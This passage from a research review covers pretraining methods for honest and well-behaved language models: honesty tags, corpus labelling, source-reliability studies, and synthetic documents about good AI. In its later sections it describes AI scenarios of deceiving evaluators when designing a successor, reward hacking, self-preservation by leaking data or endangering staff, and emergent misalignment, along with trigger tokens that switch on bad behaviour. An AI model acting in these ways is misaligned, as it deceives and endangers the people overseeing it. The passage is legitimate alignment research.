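| 1.6 billion | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 35.2 | 35.0 |

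The addresses helped at only one of the four sizes. At that size they also helped on two other corpora, by 7.5 and 2.2 points, so the gain is probably not just luck. But a gain at one size doesn't support a general claim that source tags make models more truthful.

Adding the invented address of a fact-checking website to the questions didn't do much either. When Gao and colleagues tried it, the score of the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with addresses rose from 38.5 to 40.1. The ordinary model, which had never trained with addresses, rose slightly more, from 35.2 to 37.1. Among the models that completed their training, the highest score, 41.0, came from one that trained with addresses until the end and was then tested without them. That model's average over the ten tests was more than five points below the ordinary model's. Because the score can rise when a model gets worse at nearly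 everything else, it is not a reliable sign of truthfulness.

Replacing each address with a random string of characters worked just as well for general ability. The addresses apparently help by marking which documents belong together, and their meaning isn't needed. This fits the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues, who found that a model could learn a general idea of a truthful author only when the truthful authors formed a recognizable group. A tag could create such a group even if the authors' writing styles had little in common.

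Tags seem to speed up learning only if they are fine-grained. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses let a model match ordinary training with 40 percent fewer tokens, while quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later achieved the same reduction with other fine-grained tags and found that fine-grained quality scores helped too. A tag with only two values, "honest" and "dishonest", is about as coarse as possible, so a developer would have to justify the scoring by its effect on behaviour alone.

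### The model also learns the bad mode

A conditional model learns to write bad text on demand. *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a blog post supporting the method, recommends banning the bad tag whenever the model generates text. A commenter on the post objected that a bug or leaked weights could still allow the bad mode to be switched on.

An ordinary base model can also write lies if asked to continue a fraudster's email, so tagging only makes an existing ability easier to switch on. A developer can remove the token that triggers it from anything a user types, and can delete the token from the model before releasing the weights. Someone with the weights could probably restore the behaviour by fine-tuning, but they could do much the same to an ordinary model. The token also has legitimate uses, such as producing lies to test a lie detector.

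The bad mode may also be less extreme than its name suggests. Korbak and colleagues set a strict threshold for toxicity, so 95 percent of sentences got the bad token, and most of those must have been harmless. The model tended to write toxic text after that token, but not always. A looser threshold would make the bad mode more toxic, because only the worst text would get the bad token.

A more serious difficulty is that ordinary words might trigger the bad mode. In a related fine-tuning method, described in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trainers take examples that display an unwanted trait and add an instruction asking for it, so that the model is less likely to show the trait when the instruction is absent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the idea to midtraining, using an invented "quarantine" token to mark the unwanted behaviour. Prompts containing the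 token brought misaligned behaviour back. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with ordinary English synonyms also did so in many cases, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

If honesty tags leak in the same way, blocking the exact token won't be enough. A model might associate the bad token with sales talk or political speeches, and behave as if the token were present whenever a user asks for either. The MASK benchmark tests whether models lie in situations like these.

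*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes an alternative that avoids creating a bad mode, in which a model reads risky words without being trained to produce them. In one version, those words stay in the document but do not count towards the training loss, so the model still learns to predict what follows them. In another, training penalizes the model for giving them high probability. The researchers tested this by further training a one-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5 percent of which came from toxic Reddit documents. To apply the method to honesty, a developer could train a model to predict a detective's response to a false alibi but not the alibi itself. The developer would still have to mark which sentences were lies.

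### Connecting the assistant to the good token

Users don't put control tokens in their questions, and example conversations for post-training don't normally contain them either. If the model in the worked example generated its own token, it would produce the bad one 34 percent of the time, and 70 percent of its answers would be true, the same share as for an ordinary model. The benefit therefore depends on always conditioning the assistant's answers on the good token.

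The simplest solution is to put the good token before every assistant reply, in post-training and in use. Korbak and colleagues did not test this on an assistant. They fine-tuned their conditional models only to classify text, so their results show that the models remained capable but not that they remained well behaved. Gao and colleagues did not study post-training.

Developers can also make the token unnecessary by ending training on untagged text, as Gao and colleagues did with addresses. Without that last stage, their model did badly whenever the address was missing. But if the untagged text is 70 percent true, the model will learn that untagged answers are true 70 percent of the time. To avoid this, the developer would have to end training on text that had passed the scorer, which amounts to filtering, though only for the last part of training.

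A milder version of the same idea is to leave a few segments untagged throughout. Korbak and colleagues left out the tokens for 1 percent of sentences, which slightly improved their measure of general ability and had a negligible effect on behaviour. They did not report how the model behaved when it generated text without the good token.

Tags may also make a model worse at inferring the information they provide when they are absent. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with text generated from artificial grammars, where the experimenters controlled the hidden properties that the tags described. Models trained with tags were worse at inferring those properties from a short untagged prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. Many questions to an assistant are short, so a model trained with reliability tags might be worse at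 inferring whether a document is reliable from a sentence or two.

Conditional training would not fully instill honesty even if the assistant were perfectly connected to the good token. Korbak ends the thesis by listing truthfulness and honesty among the open problems. The scorer rates one piece of text at a time, without data on how often the model would give the same answer or be right. It therefore can't check whether "I'm 70 percent sure" accurately reports the model's own uncertainty. Korbak suggests that training may need to score a set of the model's responses together. That requires a model that can already respond, so tags assigned before pretraining can't provide that feedback.

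## Labelling honesty across a whole corpus

Filtering, rewriting and tagging all need labels. Unlike a toxicity label, an honesty label depends on what the writer believed, which few documents reveal.

### What the text leaves out

Suppose someone believes the Sun goes round the Earth but writes that the Earth goes round the Sun to seem educated. The sentence is true, but the writer is lying. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) use a similar example to separate deception from factual error. They asked people to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. In later versions, participants reported their belief before and after writing, in case arguing had changed their minds. A text counted as deceptive if its author argued for something they did not believe.

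The signs that psychologists associate with lying, such as vaguer wording and fewer uses of "I", had almost no correlation with these labels. Trained classifiers did about as well as guessing, which scores about 0.5. The best prompts for language models scored between 0.53 and 0.57, except for one that scored higher by calling every text deceptive. On an older collection of sincere and faked opinions, trained classifiers had scored 0.7 to 0.8, which Velutharambath and colleagues attribute to regularities in that collection.

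Language models given a simple prompt classified most of the texts as truthful. The prompt put the author's intention above accuracy, but the models were in effect judging plausibility. Their explanations for wrong answers often cited factual correctness or the presence of personal opinions.

The models are old by now, and the largest, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, did little better than the small ones. A stronger model might notice subtler cues, but it can't recover information that the text does not contain. A better objection is that the writers produced these texts on request. *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024), which introduced the first version of the dataset, warns that people who write lies on request may not intend to deceive anyone. Lies told for financial gain might leave more traces in the text.

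The same paper points out that nobody can add a reliable deception label after collecting a text, because the label depends on the author's intention. Researchers have sometimes found labels in other sources, such as court verdicts or the rules of games that require some players to lie, but most web pages have no comparable source. Human readers can't reliably supply the labels either, because they tend to assume that what they read is sincere.

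The table shows some cases that an honesty labeller would have to handle.

| Case | Example | Is the writer honest? | Likely result of a fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | A grandmother warns that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | Yes | False |
| Lie | A splint seller who knows better gives the same warning | No | False |
| Irony | "Of course, and sneezing causes baldness" | Yes, if readers get the joke | False |
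| Fiction | A murderer in a novel gives a false alibi | Yes, since nobody is meant to believe it | False, or impossible to check |
| Advertising | "The only splint you'll ever need" | Depends on what the seller thinks and expects buyers to believe | Impossible to check |
| Quoted lie | A doctor quotes the splint seller in order to correct the claim | Yes | False, if the checker sees only the quotation |
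| Outdated truth | A 1995 textbook says there are nine planets | Yes | False today |
| Contested claim | An article from mid-2020 says COVID-19 is airborne | Usually | Depends on the date and the authority consulted |

Korbak and colleagues got better results on toxicity by tagging each sentence separately, but a labeller who sees only the quoted lie cannot tell that the doctor is correcting it. The labeller needs the whole document, and even that is not enough in the splint seller's case.

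### Rare lies and imperfect classifiers

If dishonest documents were rare, even a good classifier could flag mostly honest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of documents are dishonest and that a classifier is right 95 percent of the time on both honest and dishonest documents. In a corpus of a million documents, it would correctly flag 9,500 of the 10,000 dishonest ones. It would also flag 5 percent of the 990,000 honest ones, which is 49,500. Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged documents, or about 16 percent, would be dishonest.

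The next table compares this classifier with one that is right 55 percent of the time, which is closer to the accuracy Velutharambath and colleagues found.

| | 95% right | 55% right |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged, per million | 59,000 | 451,000 |
| Share of flagged documents that are dishonest | 16% | 1.2% |
| Share of remaining documents that are dishonest | 0.05% | 0.8% |

The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with the flagged text. Filtering with the better classifier would remove about 6 percent of the corpus and reduce the share of dishonest documents nearly twentyfold, which might be worthwhile. Tagging would work less well, because 84 percent of the text after the "dishonest" token would be honest and the model would learn little about lying from it. Rewriting would be worse still, since a language model would turn 49,500 honest documents into accounts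 of deception. The classifier would have to be right on about 99 percent of the honest documents for even half of the flagged ones to be dishonest.

The weaker classifier would be nearly useless as a filter. It would discard 45 percent of the corpus and leave text almost as dishonest as the original.

Computing power is a much smaller obstacle. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, ran a small language model over a corpus of 207 billion tokens to make it searchable, which took 240 hours on three Nvidia A100 chips. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 3,500 chip-hours. Assuming an hour on one chip costs $2, that would cost about $7,000. A scoring model of similar size should cost roughly the same, and one twenty times larger perhaps $140,000. Both are small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

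Developers reduce the cost further by using an expensive model only on a sample. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a judge model scored thousands of web documents in each subject area from 0 to 4, while cheaper classifiers handled the full collection of 97 billion documents. The team also improved the classifiers by studying cases where the classifiers disagreed with a judge model. This works for quality because a judge model can roughly detect it in a document. Its honesty scores would mostly be guesses, and the cheaper classifier would learn to reproduce them.

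### Rating the source instead

Since a developer usually can't tell whether a document is honest, one alternative is to rate its publisher. Professional raters already do this for news outlets. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that combines several such ratings and notes that the different methods broadly agree.

Coverage is poor, however, and most blogs, forums and small businesses have no rating. *CRED-1* (2026) merged two open lists of unreliable websites into a list of 2,672 domains, only 193 of which were on both original lists. Where the two disagreed about a site's category, it used the less credible one. Satire is one of the categories, so a filter built on the merged list could treat jokes as disinformation.

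A language model could fill the gaps with its own impressions of each source. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed image-reading models the same news articles under the names of eight British and American outlets. One model's trust in the outlets closely followed ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, with a rank correlation of 0.88, though with only eight outlets the plausible range runs from 0.26 to 1. The model also overrated the Daily Mail, and an outlet's name affected its judgement about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence in the article. Liao and Cao mention an earlier audit by Yang and Menczer in which language models agreed only moderately with human experts about news sources.

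A single rating for each publisher is also too crude, because a source's authority depends on the claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gives the example of NASA, which has special authority on the moon landing. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) treats this dependence as a central limitation of overall source ratings. A single rating also misses differences within a publication, since even a good newspaper prints press releases, advertisements and politicians' lies.

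Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to rate the text itself on a scale from 0.1 to 1. Its average error on 500 recent news articles was only 0.10, but the labels it learned from combined the publisher's rating with a penalty for damage that a program had done to the text. An article with common words misspelled kept 85 percent of its score, and one with its numbers altered or deleted kept 50 percent. A fluent fabrication in a respected newspaper would have kept its full score, because the labels taught the model to recognize reputable publishers' prose and signs of such damage.

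Checking individual claims is more direct, but it measures truthfulness rather than honesty, and the model doing the checking has to know the answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models handled outside claims best on subjects where their own answers were most accurate. This suggests that automated checking would be weakest on obscure claims, where a curator would need it most.

### Three proposals for a more truthful corpus

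Evans and colleagues proposed three ways to change pretraining text in *Truthful AI*:

- **Reweighting:** write new texts and filter old ones, giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions among scientists.
- **Annotation:** include texts with judgements of their truthfulness, such as flags from social media users.
- **Grounding:** add maps, pictures, sensor readings and databases that help to show whether statements are true.

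They chose truthfulness as their target partly because it doesn't require anyone to determine what an AI believes. All three proposals share that target. Reweighting is the easiest, since a developer can identify a textbook without assessing every sentence in it, and it would probably reduce the number of myths a model learns. The honesty of these genres varies more, because legal texts include the arguments of advocates who may not believe what they argue.

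Annotation means having many people label the text. It can draw on people who know the subject, but social media users may flag a post because they dislike it. Grounding provides evidence that doesn't depend on trusting any writer. A map can show that a street exists and a database can show when someone was born, but neither can show whether a writer believed what they wrote.

Evans and colleagues also expected AI systems to eventually produce most of the text on the web, which would make filtering for accuracy harder. Labelling such text for honesty requires deciding whose belief the label should describe, because a marketing page written by a model may contain a claim that its publisher has never considered.

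### Whether models can learn whom to trust

Labels would matter less if a model could infer during training which sources are reliable. A curator could then label only a few sources, or just make sure that every document named its source.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested this by fine-tuning a base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of what 60 imaginary chatbots did. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20, for which it had seen only the conflicting reports.

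| How often the unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Nobody told the model which source to trust. When TechNews was right 75 percent of the time, the model followed it 92 percent of the time, so it learned to prefer the better source but did not match its reliability. However, the test only required the model to recall a description. Early attempts to have it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

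*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) investigated whether such a lesson changes how a model learns from later text. The main experiment had two stages.

1. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model called Pythia on definitions of these aliases, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about them, such as that xyz was a queen. A random string of letters (the reliable tag) marked definitions that fitted the answers. A different string (the unreliable tag) marked definitions that did not.
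2. They trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with both tags but no questions or answers, and then asked it about the new aliases.

The model made more use of new definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Training loss was almost identical for both tags, so better memorization does not explain the difference. Something in the first stage had changed how much the model relied on each kind of statement when it answered questions.

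Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest one possible reason. Each training example pushes the network's parameters in some direction. The researchers measured these directions after the first stage and found, as they expected, that definitions with the reliable tag pushed the parameters in a direction closer to the one that would help with the related questions than definitions with the unreliable tag did. They don't know what causes this difference.

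The effect first became noticeable at a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so it does not require ordinary pretraining. But some changes in word order eliminated it, and all the data were artificial.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly who an alias referred to, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They cannot explain this, and the effect went away when they combined the two stages. If this happened in real training, marking only some sources in a corpus as reliable would not make the model discount all the others.

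### Evidence from more realistic text

No one seems to have repeated these tests in full-scale pretraining, and the closest experiments measure something else. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models from scratch on artificial facts mixed with junk, which made up seven eighths of the data. The junk greatly reduced how many useful facts the models stored, and adding a special token to the useful text reduced the damage. The paper concludes that models can detect which websites are rich in knowledge without being told. However, the experiment counted text as "useful" if its facts came up often, so a conspiracy website that repeats the same false claims might also count.

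Developers usually leave even the source's name out of pretraining data. *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by style, and suggests that pretraining with web addresses might help. Gao and colleagues' models learned to associate addresses with kinds of writing, but the experiments did not test whether the models gave more weight to claims from some sites than from others. In *Beyond URLs*, models that received both an address and a detailed quality score did not seem to use either consistently.

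Experiments on finished models are discouraging. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. To check the findings of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, it had Claude revise the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or missing. This made little difference to what the models believed. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, but clear repetition and consistency between documents mattered more. Apparently, what these models had learned about reputable institutions did not make them much more sceptical of other sources.

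Explicit warnings may not work either. The news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes models trained on documents containing false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint. The models tended to believe these claims even when the documents repeatedly denied them, called them fictitious or attributed them to a discredited conspiracy site. When the documents included specific corrections, such as the name of the real winner, the average belief rate across six claims was still 39.9 percent.

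This is a serious problem for annotation, because a "false" label is such a warning. The results may still be compatible with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose tags helped predict other text in the training data. A model would probably not learn to use a warning that has no bearing on the rest of its training data. If that explanation is right, labels need supporting text that shows their consequences, which would make labelling much more expensive.

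Models also judge sources poorly when answering questions. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news outlet had given a different figure, and recorded how far they changed their answers. The models barely distinguished reliable outlets from unreliable ones, and an outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability. Newer and larger models did no better, although the newest one tested, GPT-5, is no longer close to the frontier. Several simple instructions helped, including asking the model to rate the source first.

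*Whose Facts Win?* found a clearer preference for credible sources when two claims in the prompt contradicted each other, so the result depends on the task. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt said the predictor was right 0 percent of the time. These tests suggest that ordinary training doesn't reliably teach a model to use what it knows about sources, though they don't show what better pretraining could achieve.

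### Labelling what the model could have known

Even perfect labels across a corpus would describe the honesty and knowledge of its writers. Evans and colleagues point out that a model doesn't learn from human text when to say "I don't know", because the gaps in the writers' knowledge differ from the model's. Labels meant to teach that part of honesty have to describe the model.

Kusuma and colleagues made such labels using Pythia, whose training corpus is public. They searched the corpus for documents containing the answers to trivia questions.

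1. They looked for documents that contained both the question's key names and the correct answer, and had a language model judge whether any of the first 100 was sufficient to answer the question.
2. If none was, they searched by meaning and had the model judge the ten closest passages.
3. They labelled a question answerable if the judge accepted any document, and unanswerable if it rejected them all. They discarded the few questions that had more candidates than they could check.

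The test set contains 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones. A model should answer the first kind correctly and say "I don't know" to the second. The test set's labels depend on what one particular model has read, whereas the K2 Team's "I don't know" labels depended on the type of question.

An earlier method labelled a question unanswerable if the model didn't answer it correctly every time. Kusuma and colleagues' test classified 94.7 percent of those questions as answerable from the corpus. They conclude that the earlier method mostly detected inconsistent answers rather than a lack of knowledge.

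Their own labels are also imperfect. The judge agreed with human annotators on 82.8 percent of documents, while two humans agreed with each other on 89.5 percent. A single "yes" is enough to label a question answerable, so the chance of a mistaken "yes" grows with every document the judge reads. Some of the 94.7 percent may therefore be questions whose answers Pythia had no real chance to learn.

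More importantly, a model does not learn everything in its training data. If a fact appeared only once in Pythia's training data and the model did not learn it, "I don't know" is the honest reply, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. The benchmark measures how well a model uses its training data, which overlaps with honesty but is not the same thing.

Fine-tuning on these labels raised Pythia's combined score for correct answers and appropriate refusals from about 31 to 40 out of 100. The best system, which scored 59, searched the pretraining corpus for relevant passages before answering and said "I don't know" if a trained classifier found none sufficient. Kusuma and colleagues say they know of no earlier attempt to improve a model's honesty by considering its pretraining data. However, their system consults the corpus while answering questions and leaves it unchanged. Much of the improvement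 also comes from retrieving the right passage, which makes the system better informed.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives another reason to base labels on the model. It fine-tuned models on articles they had written, after filtering out some of the claims. Filtering by the model's internal state made the fine-tuned models more accurate than checking claims against outside documents did. If this extends to honesty, the most useful label records whether the model itself believes a sentence. Nobody can assign that label before pretraining, because the model does not yet believe anything.

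### Who decides, and what a consistent mistake would teach

Someone has to settle the contested cases, and many people have an interest in the outcome. Evans and colleagues mention political parties that want to hide scandals, companies with poor environmental records, and people in the 1950s who didn't welcome the claim that smoking causes cancer. They worry that political interests could capture any institution that judges truth for AI, and that even a neutral one could entrench the errors of its time. They recommend targeting only flagrant falsehoods, letting AI systems propose unconventional theories, and not tying new judgements too closely to old ones. Those safeguards are harder to apply to a corpus, because a developer can't easily revise a label once a model has trained on it.

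Labelling mistakes do most harm when they follow a pattern. Scattered mistakes mainly weaken the connection between the label and honesty, but consistent ones can teach a coherent falsehood, which the label makes more credible because it is usually right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that when tags were right 95 percent of the time, a model relied more on wrong definitions with the generally reliable tag than on correct definitions with the generally unreliable one. It did so even though the answers in its training data contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the correct ones.

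Research on detecting deception suggests what some of those errors would be. Language models tend to treat plausible text as sincere, so a corpus they labelled would teach a new model to equate honesty with sounding plausible. Velutharambath and colleagues also describe evidence that people writing in a second language give simpler, less detailed accounts that resemble deceptive ones. A classifier that relied on these cues would mark many of these writers as liars, much as early toxicity filters penalized African-American English.

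Developers can avoid most of this labelling by writing synthetic documents, whose labels they already know, but they still have to decide what counts as honest behaviour.

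## Adding documents about AI systems that behave well

Most of the synthetic documents researchers have written to improve a model's conduct are about AI systems. The idea reverses Turner's argument about science fiction. If a model acting as an AI assistant imitates the AI systems described in its training data, adding many accounts of honest ones should make the assistant more honest.

This approach works only if the model turns descriptions into behaviour. Tice and colleagues rely on out-of-context learning, in which a model learns a statement during training and later acts on it even though the prompt doesn't repeat it. For example, a model trained on articles about a chatbot that replies only in German might reply in German when a prompt gives it that chatbot's name.

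Anthropic had found some evidence for this with one bad behavior, reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score in training. Its researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one set of documents that encouraged reward hacking and another that discouraged it. Training on these documents increased or decreased the behavior, and the change often lasted through further post-training.

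### Four models that read different things about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. A full training run cost about $35,000. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- The ordinary model read the corpus as it was.
- The filtered model read a version without most of the text about AI.
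- The bad-examples model read the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1 percent of its training text.
- The good-examples model read the ordinary corpus plus a similar amount of text about AI systems behaving well.

The researchers wrote the test before the documents. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a textbook and a collection of articles on AI safety and had it write test scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI has to design its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers want, or pass on its own goals and make the successor look obedient to evaluators.

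For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation does the right thing, and about as many in which it does the wrong thing. The documents included research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and film summaries. Each explained why the AI acted as it did and rejected the alternative, without quoting the options from the test. The researchers produced no documents for the 1,503 scenarios based on the textbook, so they could use those scenarios to check whether a model had learned anything more general.

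The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns give results on the article questions after all four models received the same post-training. The system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Model | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, system prompt |
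|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Good examples | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI helped much more than removing text about AI. The improvement also carried over to the textbook questions, so the trained model had not just memorized what to do in particular scenarios. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dangers, so the trained model did not have to generalize very far.

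The effect of the bad examples is harder to judge, because the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time and the bad-examples model 51 percent, both close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position. Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so this tendency would pull its score towards 50 percent. The ordinary model may have been poor at telling the two actions apart.

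The filtered model's 31 percent is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the ordinary model's pretraining run came from an earlier study by O'Brien and colleagues, so differences between the runs could explain some of the gap. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their error bars show how much the scores varied with the wording of the prompt, not how much they would vary across repeated training runs.

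Filtering the corpus and adding good examples lowered the base model's rate to 4 percent. But after post-training, filtering made no consistent difference to models trained on the good examples. On this evidence, a developer who can write suitable documents has little reason to remove the corpus's other text about AI.

### What post-training changed

Post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs narrowed the differences between the models. With the system prompt, the good-examples model still chose the misaligned action 25 percentage points less often than the ordinary model.

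This comparison probably understates what post-training can do. The post-training safety data mostly concerned toxic or dangerous user requests, while the test concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the model trained on good examples got slightly worse after post-training when it had no system prompt.

They also tested two open models of about the same size from outside the experiment, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. With the system prompt, Olmo 2 chose the misaligned action 8 percent of the time and Olmo 3 13 percent. Both did about as well as the good-examples model without being trained on its added documents. Olmo 3 was trained on over ten times as much text and also went through reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out, so the comparison doesn't show which stage produced the good results. But a developer can evidently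 get a good score on this test without adding 5.5 billion tokens of stories and articles about AI.

The most puzzling result is that the model trained on bad examples ended up with a lower misalignment rate than the ordinary model, 21 percent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to target in post-training, as Li, Chen and colleagues found when they added text from 4chan. The documents may also have taught the model to distinguish good conduct from bad, since they discussed both. Neither explanation fully accounts for the sharp fall in the model's misalignment rate early in midtraining, before any post-training, while it was still training on the same proportion of bad documents.

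### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only near the end of training. For one version, they added the documents during midtraining. For another, they finished midtraining first, then trained on a further billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table gives the results for good examples on the article questions.

| When the model read the good examples | Synthetic tokens | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, system prompt |
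|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| During midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding the documents only at the very end worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with less than a tenth of the text. This is some evidence against the view that dispositions last mainly because a model acquires them early. If that view were right, the model trained on the documents throughout should have kept a clear advantage after post-training, but it did only slightly better than the model trained on them at the end. The midtraining version did noticeably worse than both, which no simple account of timing would predict.

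Bad examples also did more harm when they were added late in training. Base models trained on them during or after midtraining chose the misaligned action 67 and 74 percent of the time, respectively, well above chance. After post-training, without a system prompt, they still did so about 45 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary model. These results are the clearest evidence that text about AI can make a model choose worse actions, and they required only half a billion tokens.

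To test durability, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally stayed at the level they had reached after post-training. This is a good result for the documents, but it doesn't give them an advantage, because the ordinary model also kept its gains from post-training.

Other studies suggest that the effects may fade under different training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the harm from the same bad documents tended to disappear after training in reasoning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found that the advantage from their documents was gone after instruction-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

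The good examples did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. All four became misaligned on unrelated questions, and none of the pretraining corpora consistently helped. The good-examples model's pretraining data included millions of accounts of trustworthy AI systems, but after the financial training it recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. These results are a warning for attempts to instil honesty this way, because the medical advice in particular was incorrect but plausible.

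The documents may also have made the models slightly less capable. On seven tests of general ability, the ordinary model averaged 49 percent, the model trained on good examples throughout averaged 45, and the two trained on them late averaged 47. The largest drops were on a test of physical common sense (from 66 to 55 percent) and one of easy science questions (from 85 to 74). Tice and colleagues point out that the order of the training data also differed. They trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much of the change was due to chance.

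### How much of this is honesty?

Tice and colleagues do not report a separate score for deception. They list it among the most common topics of their questions, along with others like power seeking and self-preservation, but many scenarios combine several topics. An AI that secretly passes its goals to its successor disobeys its developers and also deceives its evaluators. A model could reject that option because it predicts that AI systems will be obedient, without having learned anything about honesty.

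Some of the questions are more specific. In one, an AI can earn more reward by sounding confident when it is unsure. In another, an AI's developers ask it to go along with training that rewards exaggerated answers. To find out whether the model itself admits uncertainty, an experimenter would still have to ask it questions it can't answer.

The answer key is also debatable in places. In one scenario, a developer has told an AI not to reveal its instructions, and a suspicious user asks whether any undisclosed instructions are influencing its replies. The key treats being open about the instructions as aligned and keeping them confidential as misaligned, so GPT-5.2, which chose confidentiality, was marked wrong. But an assistant can honestly say that it has instructions it may not discuss.

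Such cases are rare, because GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time overall. When Tice and colleagues told it to answer as a misaligned AI would, it did so 99 percent of the time. This confirms that the answer key is mostly clear, but also that a capable model can easily recognize the approved answer. The test can distinguish between small models with different expectations about AI, but it would provide little evidence about whether a leading model lies.

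The improvement may also depend on how closely the documents resembled the test. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction during midtraining, using a filtered corpus. One had 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Models trained on either collection did much worse on the test than models trained on documents based on its scenarios.

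Tice and colleagues think the resemblance could be the main reason. They also note that the stories spent many words on plot and scenery and rarely put the AI in high-stakes situations. Either way, a developer who wants a model to admit ignorance should probably write about AI systems admitting ignorance, rather than rely on stories about good AI in general. The scenario-based documents had little effect on broad personality traits such as agreeableness, which also suggests that the model learned something fairly narrow.

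### Documents that explain later examples

The documents in Tice and colleagues' study had to change behaviour by themselves, because the later post-training was about other things. Li and colleagues developed model spec midtraining, which instead uses documents to explain the example conversations the model is trained on next.

In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they favour American ones. Li and colleagues wrote two Model Specs, one for each reason, and trained a copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each. Both copies then received the same conversations.

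The copies learned different values from the conversations about cheese. The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Models trained only on the documents showed these wider preferences less strongly. The results held across four training runs.

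In the same way, documents might determine what a model learns from conversations in which an assistant says "I don't know", though Li and colleagues did not test this.

Their more realistic test measured self-preservation. A model managing a company's email discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec explaining why an AI should not act this way. It described, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on documents about this spec and then on short conversations that followed it, none of which involved running an email account. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

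| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
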